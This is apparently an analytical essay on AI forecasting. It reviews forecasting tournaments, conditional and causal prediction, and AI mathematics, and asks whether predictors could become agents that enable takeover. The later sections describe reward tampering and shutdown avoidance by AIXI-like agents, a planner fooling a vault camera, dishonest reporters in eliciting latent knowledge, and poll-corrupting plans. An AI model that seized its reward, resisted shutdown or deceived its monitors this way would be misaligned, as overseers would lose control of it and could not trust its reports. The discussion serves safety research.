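Dominus tested whether any of 527 entries had beaten the market on market questions by more than luck would explain. After a correction for the number of tests, none had, and 442 were significantly worse than the market. Without the correction, only Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did significantly better than the market.

Dominus thinks it fair to leave those two uncorrected because other people had named them three weeks earlier. That reasoning is weaker for Cassi, which the institute named because it was already leading, presumably on many of the same questions, so luck could have helped it both times. An entry called cassi also finished sixth among 173 bots in a separate Metaculus contest that spring. This is better evidence, because a system that does well in two contests probably isn't just lucky.

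The test was also a little harder than it sounds, because it compared forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, while entrants were given a price ten days older. Those with web search could look up the newer price. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than someone who copied it.

The clearest evidence of how much AI forecasters depend on the market price comes from the institute's own basic models, which it runs both with and without that price. Without it, they score 51.5 on the index, compared with 50 for always answering 50%. With it, they score 68.1, slightly less than the 70.9 they would have scored by copying the price.

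Good Judgment suspects that the top systems also rely on market prices, but with more steps. It cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. It also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system matched but didn't beat the market, and listed market trackers as important evidence. Before the rate cut of September 2025, Good Judgment's forecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market price implied a probability in the low 90s. That is an advantage of less than 0.01 on the Brier scale for one question, which is very little evidence, though Good Judgment says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

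The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right, so the prices don't make the comparison unfair. But they do affect what the result means. A system that only repeats the price adds no information to what the traders already have, so it can't have the kind of lead that the takeover argument requires. It would also be a poor replacement for the traders, because without them there would be no price to repeat. Cassi apparently adds something to the price, but few other entries do.

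The institute promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline, but by early December it had apparently not published any results. Good Judgment expects the new round to repeat the old flaws. It would prefer a continuous contest in which forecasters can update their forecasts, with a range of time horizons and questions from real decision-makers.

### The Metaculus tournaments

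Metaculus avoids several of these problems by having people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. Between January and April 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, chosen by Metaculus for their records on the site, answered a random third of the questions, of which 99 counted.

The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had only the last hour and a half. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on questions the professionals didn't answer, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. Each team's answer to a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

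The score for a question is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability),

using the probabilities that the teams gave to what actually happened. If the bots said 60% and the professionals 50%, the bots get about 18 points. If the bots said 40%, they lose about 22. A score of zero means a tie. The last column of the table turns each average score into a probability: what the bots would have given to an outcome that the professionals put at 50%.

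| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 45.7% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 49.9% |

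The summer figures come from Wilson, and the interval is a rough estimate based on the p-value of 0.935. Good Judgment wrote in July that the professionals had led all of these contests "by a large margin". That was true until mid-2025, but it was no longer true after the spring result.

The bots showed no clear improvement for a year and then nearly closed the gap. Newer models probably explain part of this, since nearly all the best bots whose makers answered a survey used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Better engineering seems to have helped too. In every earlier season, at least one of Metaculus's own bots made the top ten, but in spring the best of them came 18th.

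Individual bots did worse than the team. Metaculus reports that nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in spring. On a scale that compares each forecaster with all the others, the best professional averaged 25.3 points and the best bot 20.5. By summer only four professionals outscored every bot, though people still took six of the top ten places.

The teams tied even though the individual professionals were better than the individual bots. One likely reason is that the bots worked separately, while the professionals could see each other's forecasts, so each professional already had some of the benefit of a team and taking the median added less. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals' team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding many more bots worsened the score, and in summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

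A buyer who wants professional accuracy from a machine should probably pay for several good systems and combine them, which is still cheap. A tie between teams of bots and professionals is good evidence for the obsolescence argument, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. It gives little support to the takeover argument, because even the favourable end of the spring interval, 2.37, would mean that the bots gave only 51.2% where the professionals gave 50%.

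### The Metaculus Cup

The third contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, is open to anyone. The Hindustan Times reported that an AI system won it on 5 September, the first time a machine had done so. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants forecast things like the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship would spread beyond the passengers.

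Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them, and it was also leading a separate contest for bots at the time. If this is typical, anyone who can rent the latest language models can build a forecaster close to the best. A large private lead would then be hard to keep, which would weaken the version of the takeover argument in which one operator has a much better predictor than everyone else.

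The Cup is weaker evidence about accuracy than the other two contests. Its human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and de Neufville calls results of this kind exhibition results. The scoring also rewards forecasters for staying close to the truth over time, which favors a machine that can revise every forecast day and night. Constant revision is an advantage in practice, but it is a different skill from predicting events further in advance.

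### Where nobody has shown much skill

All three contests mainly test short-range questions about whether something will happen. Decision-makers more often want to know what will happen if they do something. A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another occurs, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. Astral Codex Ten reported in November that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The systems seemed to lack a full concept of a condition. The institute's researchers think the best systems have improved but remain behind top superforecasters, and they expect a new benchmark within months.

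They also want to test causal forecasts, which predict what would happen if someone made a condition true. They are using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Unlike with an election, a researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what difference it makes. This provides answers to score the forecasts against, though the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting might be different in the real world.

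Long-range AI forecasts have hardly any track record. The Cup's questions cover four months, and capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check their forecasts for 2035. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the startup Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years. He may be right, but this is an opinion. In principle, researchers could test long-range forecasting by training a model only on text from before some date and having it forecast the following decades, if they could keep all later knowledge out.

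Human forecasters have a poor record of predicting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd predicted that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI systems had reached 94% by September.

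The worst misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set that carries a million-dollar prize for each solution, in about 2054. AI solved a problem on that level in 2026. As late as that summer, top human and AI forecasters had given this a 5% chance of happening during the year, for a Brier score of about 0.90.

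Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, one in twenty of the events given a 5% chance will happen. Some experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten also think the many misses come from a single error. AI abilities tend to rise together, so someone who underestimates the general trend will be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at once. But both superforecasters and subject experts had already underestimated AI progress in an earlier Forecasting Research Institute study of 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. They overestimated progress in climate technology, so a general distrust of new technology doesn't explain the error.

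A more likely explanation is that superforecasters start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little. This works well when the world changes slowly but fails when a trend is steep. The prompt for Metaculus's bots tells them to do the same. Asking an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't help much, because it then raises its estimates for everything related to AI without working out what would follow from faster progress.

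Both people and machines failed in these ways, so the failures aren't evidence that people forecast better. They do suggest that the best forecasters are not always close to the limit of possible accuracy. According to Todd, the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and someone who read their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have done well. Superforecasters could therefore have avoided some of their error with information that other people had, or with a better theory. But the company heads' record is weak evidence of skill, because they have reasons to be optimistic whatever the evidence, and optimistic forecasts tend to be more accurate during a boom.

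### What the next two years could show

By December 2026, AI systems had matched the best human forecasters on short-range questions but had not shown a large lead over them. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander expects the next year or two to show whether they plateau at about the human level or continue to improve far beyond it.

The Metaculus score gives some idea of what to look for. At the lowest of Alexander's ceilings, a machine could divide the questions that people put at 50% into groups with true chances of 64% and 36%. Its average score on them would be

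100 × (0.64 × ln(0.64/0.5) + 0.36 × ln(0.36/0.5)) ≈ 4.

The same calculation for his highest ceiling gives about 12. With 99 such questions, chance could easily move the average by five points, so the smaller lead would often not show up in a single season. About 400 questions, or four seasons, would usually be enough to detect it. Real contests also include easier questions, where there is less to gain.

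If a team of bots stayed several points ahead of the professionals for four or more seasons, it would be very hard to argue that trained people are near the limit of accuracy on questions of this kind. The result would be even more convincing if the people worked in teams and updated their forecasts, as Good Judgment wants. A lead only on dataset questions would be weaker evidence, because Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about geopolitics.

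A plateau would be harder to interpret. If the bots' score stayed near zero until the end of 2028 while the same models kept improving at mathematics and programming, the claim that forecasting is near its limit would gain a lot of support, particularly if systems with different data and methods all stopped at the same level. But the systems might also stop there because they read the same news as people and learned the same habits.

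Professional forecasters could also tie with an AI by copying it. They increasingly use AI, and anyone who can see a better AI forecast can adopt it, so the human score would rise with the AI's and the gap would stay at zero however good the AI became. To rule this out, the organisers would need some forecasters who work without AI. The 2024 baseline is ageing, but it is less exposed to this problem because the superforecasters who set it had only much weaker AI to consult.

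## Whether better prediction means better decisions

Even a perfectly accurate forecast doesn't tell anyone what to do by itself, so the obsolescence argument needs its fourth premise, that better predictions give better decisions. In standard decision theory, the value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ P(outcome if we do a) × U(outcome),

where P is a probability, U is how good or bad the outcome would be, and the sum covers every possible outcome. The best decision is the action with the highest V. A predictor can fill in probabilities, but they have to be the chances of what would happen if we acted. Somebody also has to think of the actions, and somebody has to judge what the outcomes are worth.

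Even the right kind of forecast helps only if it can change what someone does. Suppose a town can spend $1 million on sandbags to prevent $5 million of flood damage. The purchase is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 20%. If the old forecast was 60% and a better one is 90%, the town buys the sandbags either way and gains nothing from the extra accuracy. If the better forecast is 10%, the town can skip the sandbags and save $500,000 on average. A lead in forecasting contests is therefore worth more for some decisions than for others.

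### Conditional and causal forecasts

Astral Codex Ten explains why a conditional forecast may not tell a decision-maker what they need to know. Suppose a voter in 2025 asks whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. A conditional forecast gives the chance of a bad economy if we observe a Democratic win. The voter wants a causal forecast, which gives the chance of a bad economy if voters make the Democrats win. The two can differ because tariffs or a war might damage the economy before the election, turn people against the Republican president and help the Democrats win. The bad economy might then continue into 2027.

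The difference can be large, as in this invented example. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is already bad on election day. The Democrats have an 80% chance of winning if it is and a 40% chance if it isn't. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 70% chance of still being bad in 2027, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. A perfect forecaster would put the chance of a bad economy in 2027 at 53% if the Democrats win and 33% if they lose. These forecasts differ only because a Democratic win is a sign that the economy was probably already bad. The election itself has no effect on the economy in this example, so the causal forecast is 45% either way.

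A prediction market can settle the conditional question by taking bets on the economy and refunding them if the Democrats lose. A trader who knows that the election makes no difference to the economy should still be willing to pay up to 53 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the predicted outcome happens, because it pays whatever the cause. Settling the causal question would require observing the same year after both election results, which is impossible.

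The two kinds of forecast agree when chance decides whether the condition is met. If a company tosses a coin to choose which of its shops will cut prices, the two groups of shops don't differ systematically beforehand, so apart from luck, any later difference between them is an effect of the cut. Elections aren't decided by chance, so the two kinds of forecast may differ when the condition is an election result.

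Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a forecaster can build a causal forecast from conditional ones by adding variables. In the example, the forecaster would consider a bad and a good economy on election day separately, find that the winner makes no difference in either case, and average the two results to get 45%. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is too many forecasts to ask of a person, but a machine can make them with a little more computing time. At least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

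This works only if the forecaster chooses the right variables. A forecaster who leaves out the state of the economy on election day gets 53% and 33% again. Adding the wrong variable can also do harm. If the winner writes next year's budget, a forecaster who holds that budget fixed leaves out part of the effect the voter asked about. Choosing the variables therefore requires some theory of how elections and economies work.

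The institute's tests on Freeciv, a strategy game that can be replayed, can show whether a forecaster gets the causal answer right. Suppose the forecaster is asked whether building a harbour helps a player hold an island until turn 100. Players who chose to build one may have been winning already, so their results give only the conditional probability of holding the island, not the harbour's effect. If researchers replayed one saved game 1,000 times with the harbour and 1,000 times without it, the measured effect would have a standard error of at most about two percentage points. They could then compare the forecast with a close estimate of the true probability, which they can't do for an election because it can't be replayed.

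The game may be an easier test than politics, though, because Freeciv's rules are written down. A model can know in advance almost everything that might matter in the game, whereas in politics a large part of the work is finding out what matters. A model that succeeded at Freeciv might therefore still be a poor adviser to a government, although one that failed would probably be a poor adviser too.

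Both arguments depend on causal forecasts. A minister who replaces advisers with a predictor needs to know what each policy would do, and so does anyone who hopes to use a predictor to take power. People who only place small bets don't need causal forecasts, because their bets don't affect the result.

### The Wright brothers and the evidence

Felin and Holweg have a deeper objection to the fourth premise. They describe a common picture of decision-making in which data provide information, information produces a prediction, and the prediction guides the decision. They think the most important decisions begin instead with a belief that the data don't yet support and a search for the missing data.

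Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that people would never fly, because no bird heavier than 50 pounds could. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, said he had not "the slightest molecule of faith" in it. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896. In 1903, after a public failure by the scientist Samuel Langley, the New York Times estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

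Wilbur Wright had written of being "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother Orville divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel and tested wings of different shapes at different angles, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high. They also studied how birds position their wings in a turn, whereas LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh. Felin and Holweg conclude that a rational person who matched beliefs to the evidence would have given up, and that a machine trained on the evidence would have done the same.

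I don't think the Wright brothers' story supports that conclusion. All the bad forecasts in it came from people. The Wrights didn't need to believe they would succeed, because if success would have been worth 100 times what the experiments cost, any chance above 1% would have justified trying. A forecaster could have told them their chance was 2%, and they could have agreed and carried on. They also used a lot of data, including records of earlier flights that they requested from the Smithsonian.

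Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case in which the doubters were wrong, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or merely early. To show that human stubbornness beats prediction, one would also have to count the many people with equally stubborn beliefs who built machines that never flew.

Felin and Holweg also argue that a language model trained in 1633 on everything written up to then would have contradicted Galileo, because most of the texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe. This is a fair criticism of a system that repeats the majority view. But scoring a system on how well it predicted new observations, such as the phases of Venus that Galileo saw through his telescope, would have pushed it away from the standard model of the planets, however many books defended that model.

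The point about experiments is much stronger. The Wrights could not have got their wind tunnel measurements from reading. In *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, Hunter accepts that a model that can't act on its surroundings can't produce new knowledge about them. But Hunter argues that an experiment is a sequence of actions, and that a model that can learn to predict the next word could learn to predict the next useful action. Hunter also got a 2024 model to entertain the idea that tables are conscious by telling it to be a creative scientist. That shows only that a model can be contrarian on request, and it is harder to find the rare contrarian idea that is worth testing.

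A pure predictor can't run experiments because it has no access to the world, and a person who could only read would have the same limitation. The predictor's owner can remove that limitation by connecting it to a laboratory or letting it direct people who have one.

### The puzzles that models failed in 2024

Felin and Sako support the theory with evidence that language models only repeat what they have memorised. They describe a puzzle with a scrambled alphabet that begins a, u, c, d. People can easily say that u follows a, but models often struggled with problems of this kind. Models were also asked how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has four brothers and one sister. Many answered one instead of two, leaving out Alice herself.

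*Humanity's First Exam*, Google's set of easy questions asked in slightly different versions, is the closest recent test of such slips. The best models still failed some of the questions, but their failures fell far short of the breakdown that Felin and Sako describe. Most of the errors involved reading pictures rather than reasoning in words.

Felin and Sako's third example, ARC, is a set of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet designed to resist memorisation. A system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. When Felin and Sako wrote, people still did much better than any algorithm, including OpenAI's o3 model of December 2024. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from a laboratory at the company Cognizant, reports that a tiny model, trained from scratch in about four hours on a single chip,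 solved about 76% of a public set of the original puzzles. The model had trained on many altered versions of ARC puzzles, so its score is stronger evidence that the puzzles have learnable patterns than that the model can reason in general.

The second version of ARC was meant to be harder than the first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual contest rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, on puzzles the organisers keep private.

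The third version is the most relevant to the Wright brothers because it requires experiments. A system has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by trying things, without instructions. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only its notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote the rules of each game as logical statements, invented a shorthand for them, and used them to plan its next moves.

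The gap between the two scores comes mostly from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued in July that the standard test made an earlier model look worse by discarding its reasoning between moves. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but the comparison seems fair to me because human players also remember their reasoning between moves.

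Felin and Holweg describe human thought as forming a theory, testing it and revising it, and that description also fits what Astra did in these games. The remaining objection is that a game gives immediate feedback, its rules never change, and losing does no harm.

### What AI mathematics shows about novelty

Felin and Holweg wrote that language models can't solve new problems or generate new knowledge, though they added that future systems might reproduce the reasoning they regard as human. Unsolved problems in mathematics have since provided a severe test of this claim, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found.

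On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's Claude models, and it came with 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, quotes the groups that maintain Lean and its library as having "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

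The Riemann hypothesis was only the most famous case. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not mostly disproving conjectures by searching for counterexamples.

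A defender of Felin and Sako could call all this recombination, which Felin and Sako accept AI can do. Alpöge describes the Riemann proof as a descendant of an older argument by the mathematician Stepanov, and GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* (2026) reports that many other AI proofs joined ideas from distant branches of mathematics. But human mathematicians do this too, so if it doesn't count as novelty, a good deal of human mathematics isn't novel either. Some of the methods were also new enough for other people to use. In May, OpenAI disproved a geometry conjecture that had been open since 1946, and within a week human researchers had adapted the technique to disprove another, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026).

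So models can sometimes go beyond their data. It is less clear who deserves credit for choosing the direction. In the announcement quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he was working towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting and steered the work to the right place, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

People had also posed the problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies might close lines of research without producing new techniques or questions. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026), a veteran mathematician gives the example of the mathematics that made MRI scans much faster, which began when someone asked whether a few measurements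 could be enough to reconstruct an image. The mathematician thinks current models wouldn't have known to ask that. This is an opinion, but a model's success on a list of existing problems isn't evidence against it.

Business and politics also lack anything like Lean, the software that checks proofs. A mathematician can check a proof without waiting for the world to respond, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems, and they solved 372. A founder with that success rate would ruin about ten companies for each one that worked, and a government can't try thousands of constitutions to find a good one. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* distinguishes fields that rely on deduction from fields that need experiments. Physics partly depends on experiments, and an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the word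 fragments that models process) without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Yudkowsky, whom Zvi also quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test".

Felin and Sako's best evidence about business comes from venture capital. They say a 2023 paper by Bonelli found that investors who use machine learning favour companies that resemble past ones, and that such companies are less likely to become major successes. Those investors' tools predate the systems that now solve open problems, so the finding may not apply to the newer systems. But it does show how an accurate forecast can make a decision worse. An investor who wants a few enormous successes but ranks companies by their chance of doing reasonably well will reject unusual companies, including ones that could succeed as Airbnb did.

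Felin and Holweg add that if every company has the same predictor, they will all tend to make the same choices and none will gain an advantage. This is right, but it gives a company as much reason to want private data or a better machine as to want human strategists.

### Cheap prediction and the price of judgement

The remaining part of the formula is U, the value of each outcome. In *Prediction Machines*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that AI makes human judgement more valuable by making prediction cheaper. When the price of something falls, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheaper cars increase the demand for petrol. The economists argue that people use prediction together with judgement to make decisions, and they define judgement as working out how much each possible outcome matters.

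A medical example shows when better prediction leads to better decisions. Suppose an operation cures a painful condition in 90% of patients and kills the other 10%. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 100, half of the patients rate life with the pain at 95, and half rate it at 70. A hospital can apply one rule to everyone or decide for each patient based on their rating. The table gives the average result of the best policy for each of three kinds of forecast. In the middle row, a test shows whether a patient's risk of death is 2% or 18%, with half of the patients at each level.

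| Forecast of each patient's risk | One rule for all | Patients' own values known | Gain from knowing the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for everyone | 90 | 92.5 | 2.5 |
| 2% or 18% | 90.25 | 93.25 | 3 |
| Certain knowledge of who will die | 98.25 | 98.25 | 0 |

At first, better prediction makes it more useful to know what patients want, as the economists say. But once the hospital knows who will survive, it no longer needs to know what patients want, because they all want the operation only if they would survive it. Better prediction can therefore replace judgement as well as raise its value. Judgement keeps its value when the outcomes themselves involve a trade-off. If the operation is certain to end both a pianist's pain and their career, even perfect prediction won't settle whether the pianist should have it.

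### Learning what someone wants from what they choose

Kahneman didn't want this kind of judgement to be reserved for humans, because he thought a program that had learned from a person's choices would choose better than the person. He cited as evidence equations that imitate clinicians and outperform them.

The comparison with clinicians is weaker than it looks, because researchers could check the clinicians' judgments against actual diagnoses, but there is no similar way to check whether someone's choices were right. The program's choices are better than the person's own only if the person has stable values, the person's choices reveal those values, and departures from the usual pattern are mistakes.

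A diner might order fish 70 times and meat 30 times. Those totals don't show whether a program that always orders fish would serve the diner well. If ordering meat was a slip each time, the program would have improved those 30 meals. If the diner likes some variety, the program will make dinner worse. If the diner ordered fish for the first 70 meals and has eaten meat ever since, the program will be wrong every night from now on.

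A cleverer program would use the order of the choices, but the better it ignored slips, the more slowly it would respond to a real change of taste. Suppose the diner slips on 30% of evenings, and the program orders whatever the diner chose most often in the last 21 meals. Slips will cause it to order the wrong dish only about 3% of the time, but after a real change of taste it will typically take about 11 meals to catch up. If it uses only the last three meals, it will catch up in about two, but slips will cause it to order the wrong dish 22% of the time, which is hardly better than the diner. The diner can avoid the delay by saying, "I've gone off fish." For choices that people make once or twice in a lifetime, such as whether to have a child, the program has hardly any past choices to learn from.

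Choices also depend on what people believe. In the hospital example, a patient who refuses an operation with a 3% risk of death seems to rate life with the pain above 97. But if the patient wrongly thought the risk was 30%, the refusal shows only that they rate it above 70. A program that knows the true risk and assumes the patient knows it too will learn the wrong value. It could avoid this by telling patients the risk before they choose, which means keeping them involved in the decision.

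Removing noise also doesn't remove bias. Someone who smokes every day but wishes they didn't makes very consistent choices, and a program that copied those choices would keep buying cigarettes. Kahneman spent much of his career showing that people make predictable mistakes, so it is odd that he trusted their average choice so much here.

His claim is more plausible, and easier to test, for small, repeated decisions where the person soon knows whether they are pleased. A program could choose the diner's meal on a randomly selected half of occasions, without the diner knowing which, and the diner could rate every meal. If the program's meals got better ratings, some of the variation in the diner's own choices was probably error. Such a test would be much harder to run for a career or a marriage. A government that knew exactly what every citizen wants would still have to decide how much weight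 to give each of them when they disagree.

Without something like Kahneman's claim, the obsolescence argument supports only the conclusion that people should stop relying on their own forecasts. They would still have to decide what they want. The takeover argument doesn't depend on the claim, because a person who wants to outmanoeuvre others needs to predict their choices but doesn't need to know whether those choices are good for them.

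## How a prediction system could become a system that acts

A forecast does not control events by itself. If a machine predicts an 80% chance of a coup and nobody sees the number, the coup is as likely as before. The takeover argument therefore depends on its third premise, that a predictor can become something that acts, or that people can use it as one. The obsolescence argument depends on a weaker premise, that people can read a forecast and act on it themselves.

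### A planner in a few lines of code

The shortest route from prediction to action is a search. The owner lists some possible actions, asks the predictor what each would lead to, and carries out the one with the highest V(a), the probability-weighted value from decision theory. A computer can do this in a few lines of Python:

```
def score(a):
    return sum(predict(o, do=a) * value(o) for o in outcomes)

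carry_out(max(actions, key=score))
```

All the skill is in `predict`. Anyone who swaps in a better predictor gets a better planner without changing another line.

The program is easy to write but hard to use well. If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10²⁰ plans, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. Practical planners have to guess which plans are worth checking. The predictor must also forecast what a plan would cause, and current AI forecasters haven't been shown to do this well.

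Searching for the best plan also tends to select plans that the predictor overrates. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worthless, and the predictor's estimate of each one is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of $1 million. The best-looking plan will typically appear to be worth about $3.2 million. So a predictor whose errors are small on average can still mislead a planner badly. A good record in forecasting tournaments is only weak evidence that a system would plan well, because nobody chooses tournament questions to exploit the forecaster's errors.

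### AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an idealised planner called AIXI. It combines Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable method that weights every program by its length, with a search over actions. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward. Write h for everything that has happened so far, e for what comes next, r(e) for the reward it contains, and ξ for the probability that the weighted programs give. The value of being at h is

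V(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [r(e) + V(h, a, e)],

where the sum covers every possible e, and V is zero after the last step. AIXI takes the action that achieves this maximum.

V appears on both sides, so AIXI plans all the way to the last step and takes into account what it will learn along the way. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 on every turn, and another has a 5% chance of being a lever that gives 10 on every turn and otherwise always gives nothing. With one turn left, the safe lever is better, because the other is worth only 0.5 on average. With 20 turns left, trying the unknown lever once and switching back if it fails is worth 0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 19, or about 28, compared with 20 for the safe lever. AIXI therefore tries the unknown lever without having been explicitly programmed to explore.

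Nobody can build AIXI, and it has perfect versions of everything that makes real planning hard, but it shows that a general agent needs nothing in principle beyond prediction, a reward and a search. It also shows a danger in the reward, because AIXI maximises the number it receives as input, whatever the people sending that number intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 result that the best way to maximise reward, where this is feasible, is to seize control of the reward mechanism and avoid being switched off.

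### When the best plan fools the camera

A planner that judges success by a sensor has a similar problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people rate the predicted pictures, and the system carries out the sequence that leads to the best one. Suppose the predictor gives these figures for a night when a thief may come:

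| Action | Chance that the camera shows a diamond | Chance that the diamond is there |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 90% | 90% |
| Close the steel shutters | 97% | 97% |
| Tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens | 99% | 90% |

A search based on the camera picks the photograph because it scores higher than the shutters. The program needs no intention to deceive anyone. Anyone would spot this trick, but a capable system might choose among sequences of thousands of actions that no human could follow. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because the search would then favour plans that fool every camera.

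The predictor must somehow represent the photograph, or it couldn't forecast the picture so well. Developers could try to find out where the diamond is by training an extra part of the system, called a reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor represents, using simple cases where people are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would pass this training. One translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms, while the other works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. They agree whenever people are right, so training on those cases doesn't distinguish them. When the photograph goes up, the first reporter gives a 90% chance that the diamond is there, while the second reports that it is safe.

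*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that gives feedback only on a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. The theorem doesn't show that a dishonest system is likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that inspect the system's internal workings.

The problem matters to anyone who hopes to use a planner to take power. A political party that told a planner to maximise the party's predicted poll ratings might get a plan for corrupting the polls. Such plans would make the planner less useful to its owner and harder to control.

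### Would people keep AI as a tool?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that people could build AI that makes plans without carrying them out. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver, but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought much more capable AI could work the same way and criticised the institute where Yudkowsky worked for neglecting the idea.

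Yudkowsky replied that showing people a plan isn't enough to make it safe. A driver can understand a route, but if a program searches billions of plans for a way to cure a disease, the people who read the plan it picks may have no idea what else that plan would do. If they follow it, they take the actions that the program doesn't take itself.

This is a good reply about plans but a weaker one about plain forecasts. An agent with the goal of getting people to carry umbrellas would report whatever chance of rain achieved that, and would raise the number if people became harder to persuade. An honest predictor that estimates a 30% chance reports 30% regardless of how people will respond. The predictor doesn't become an agent when people act on its answers, though asking it about thousands of plans and following the best one comes close to making it one.

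In 2016 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools anyway. A tool has to wait for a person at every step, so an agent is faster and cheaper. Agents should also become more intelligent, because they can choose what to read, which calculations to run and which experiments to try.

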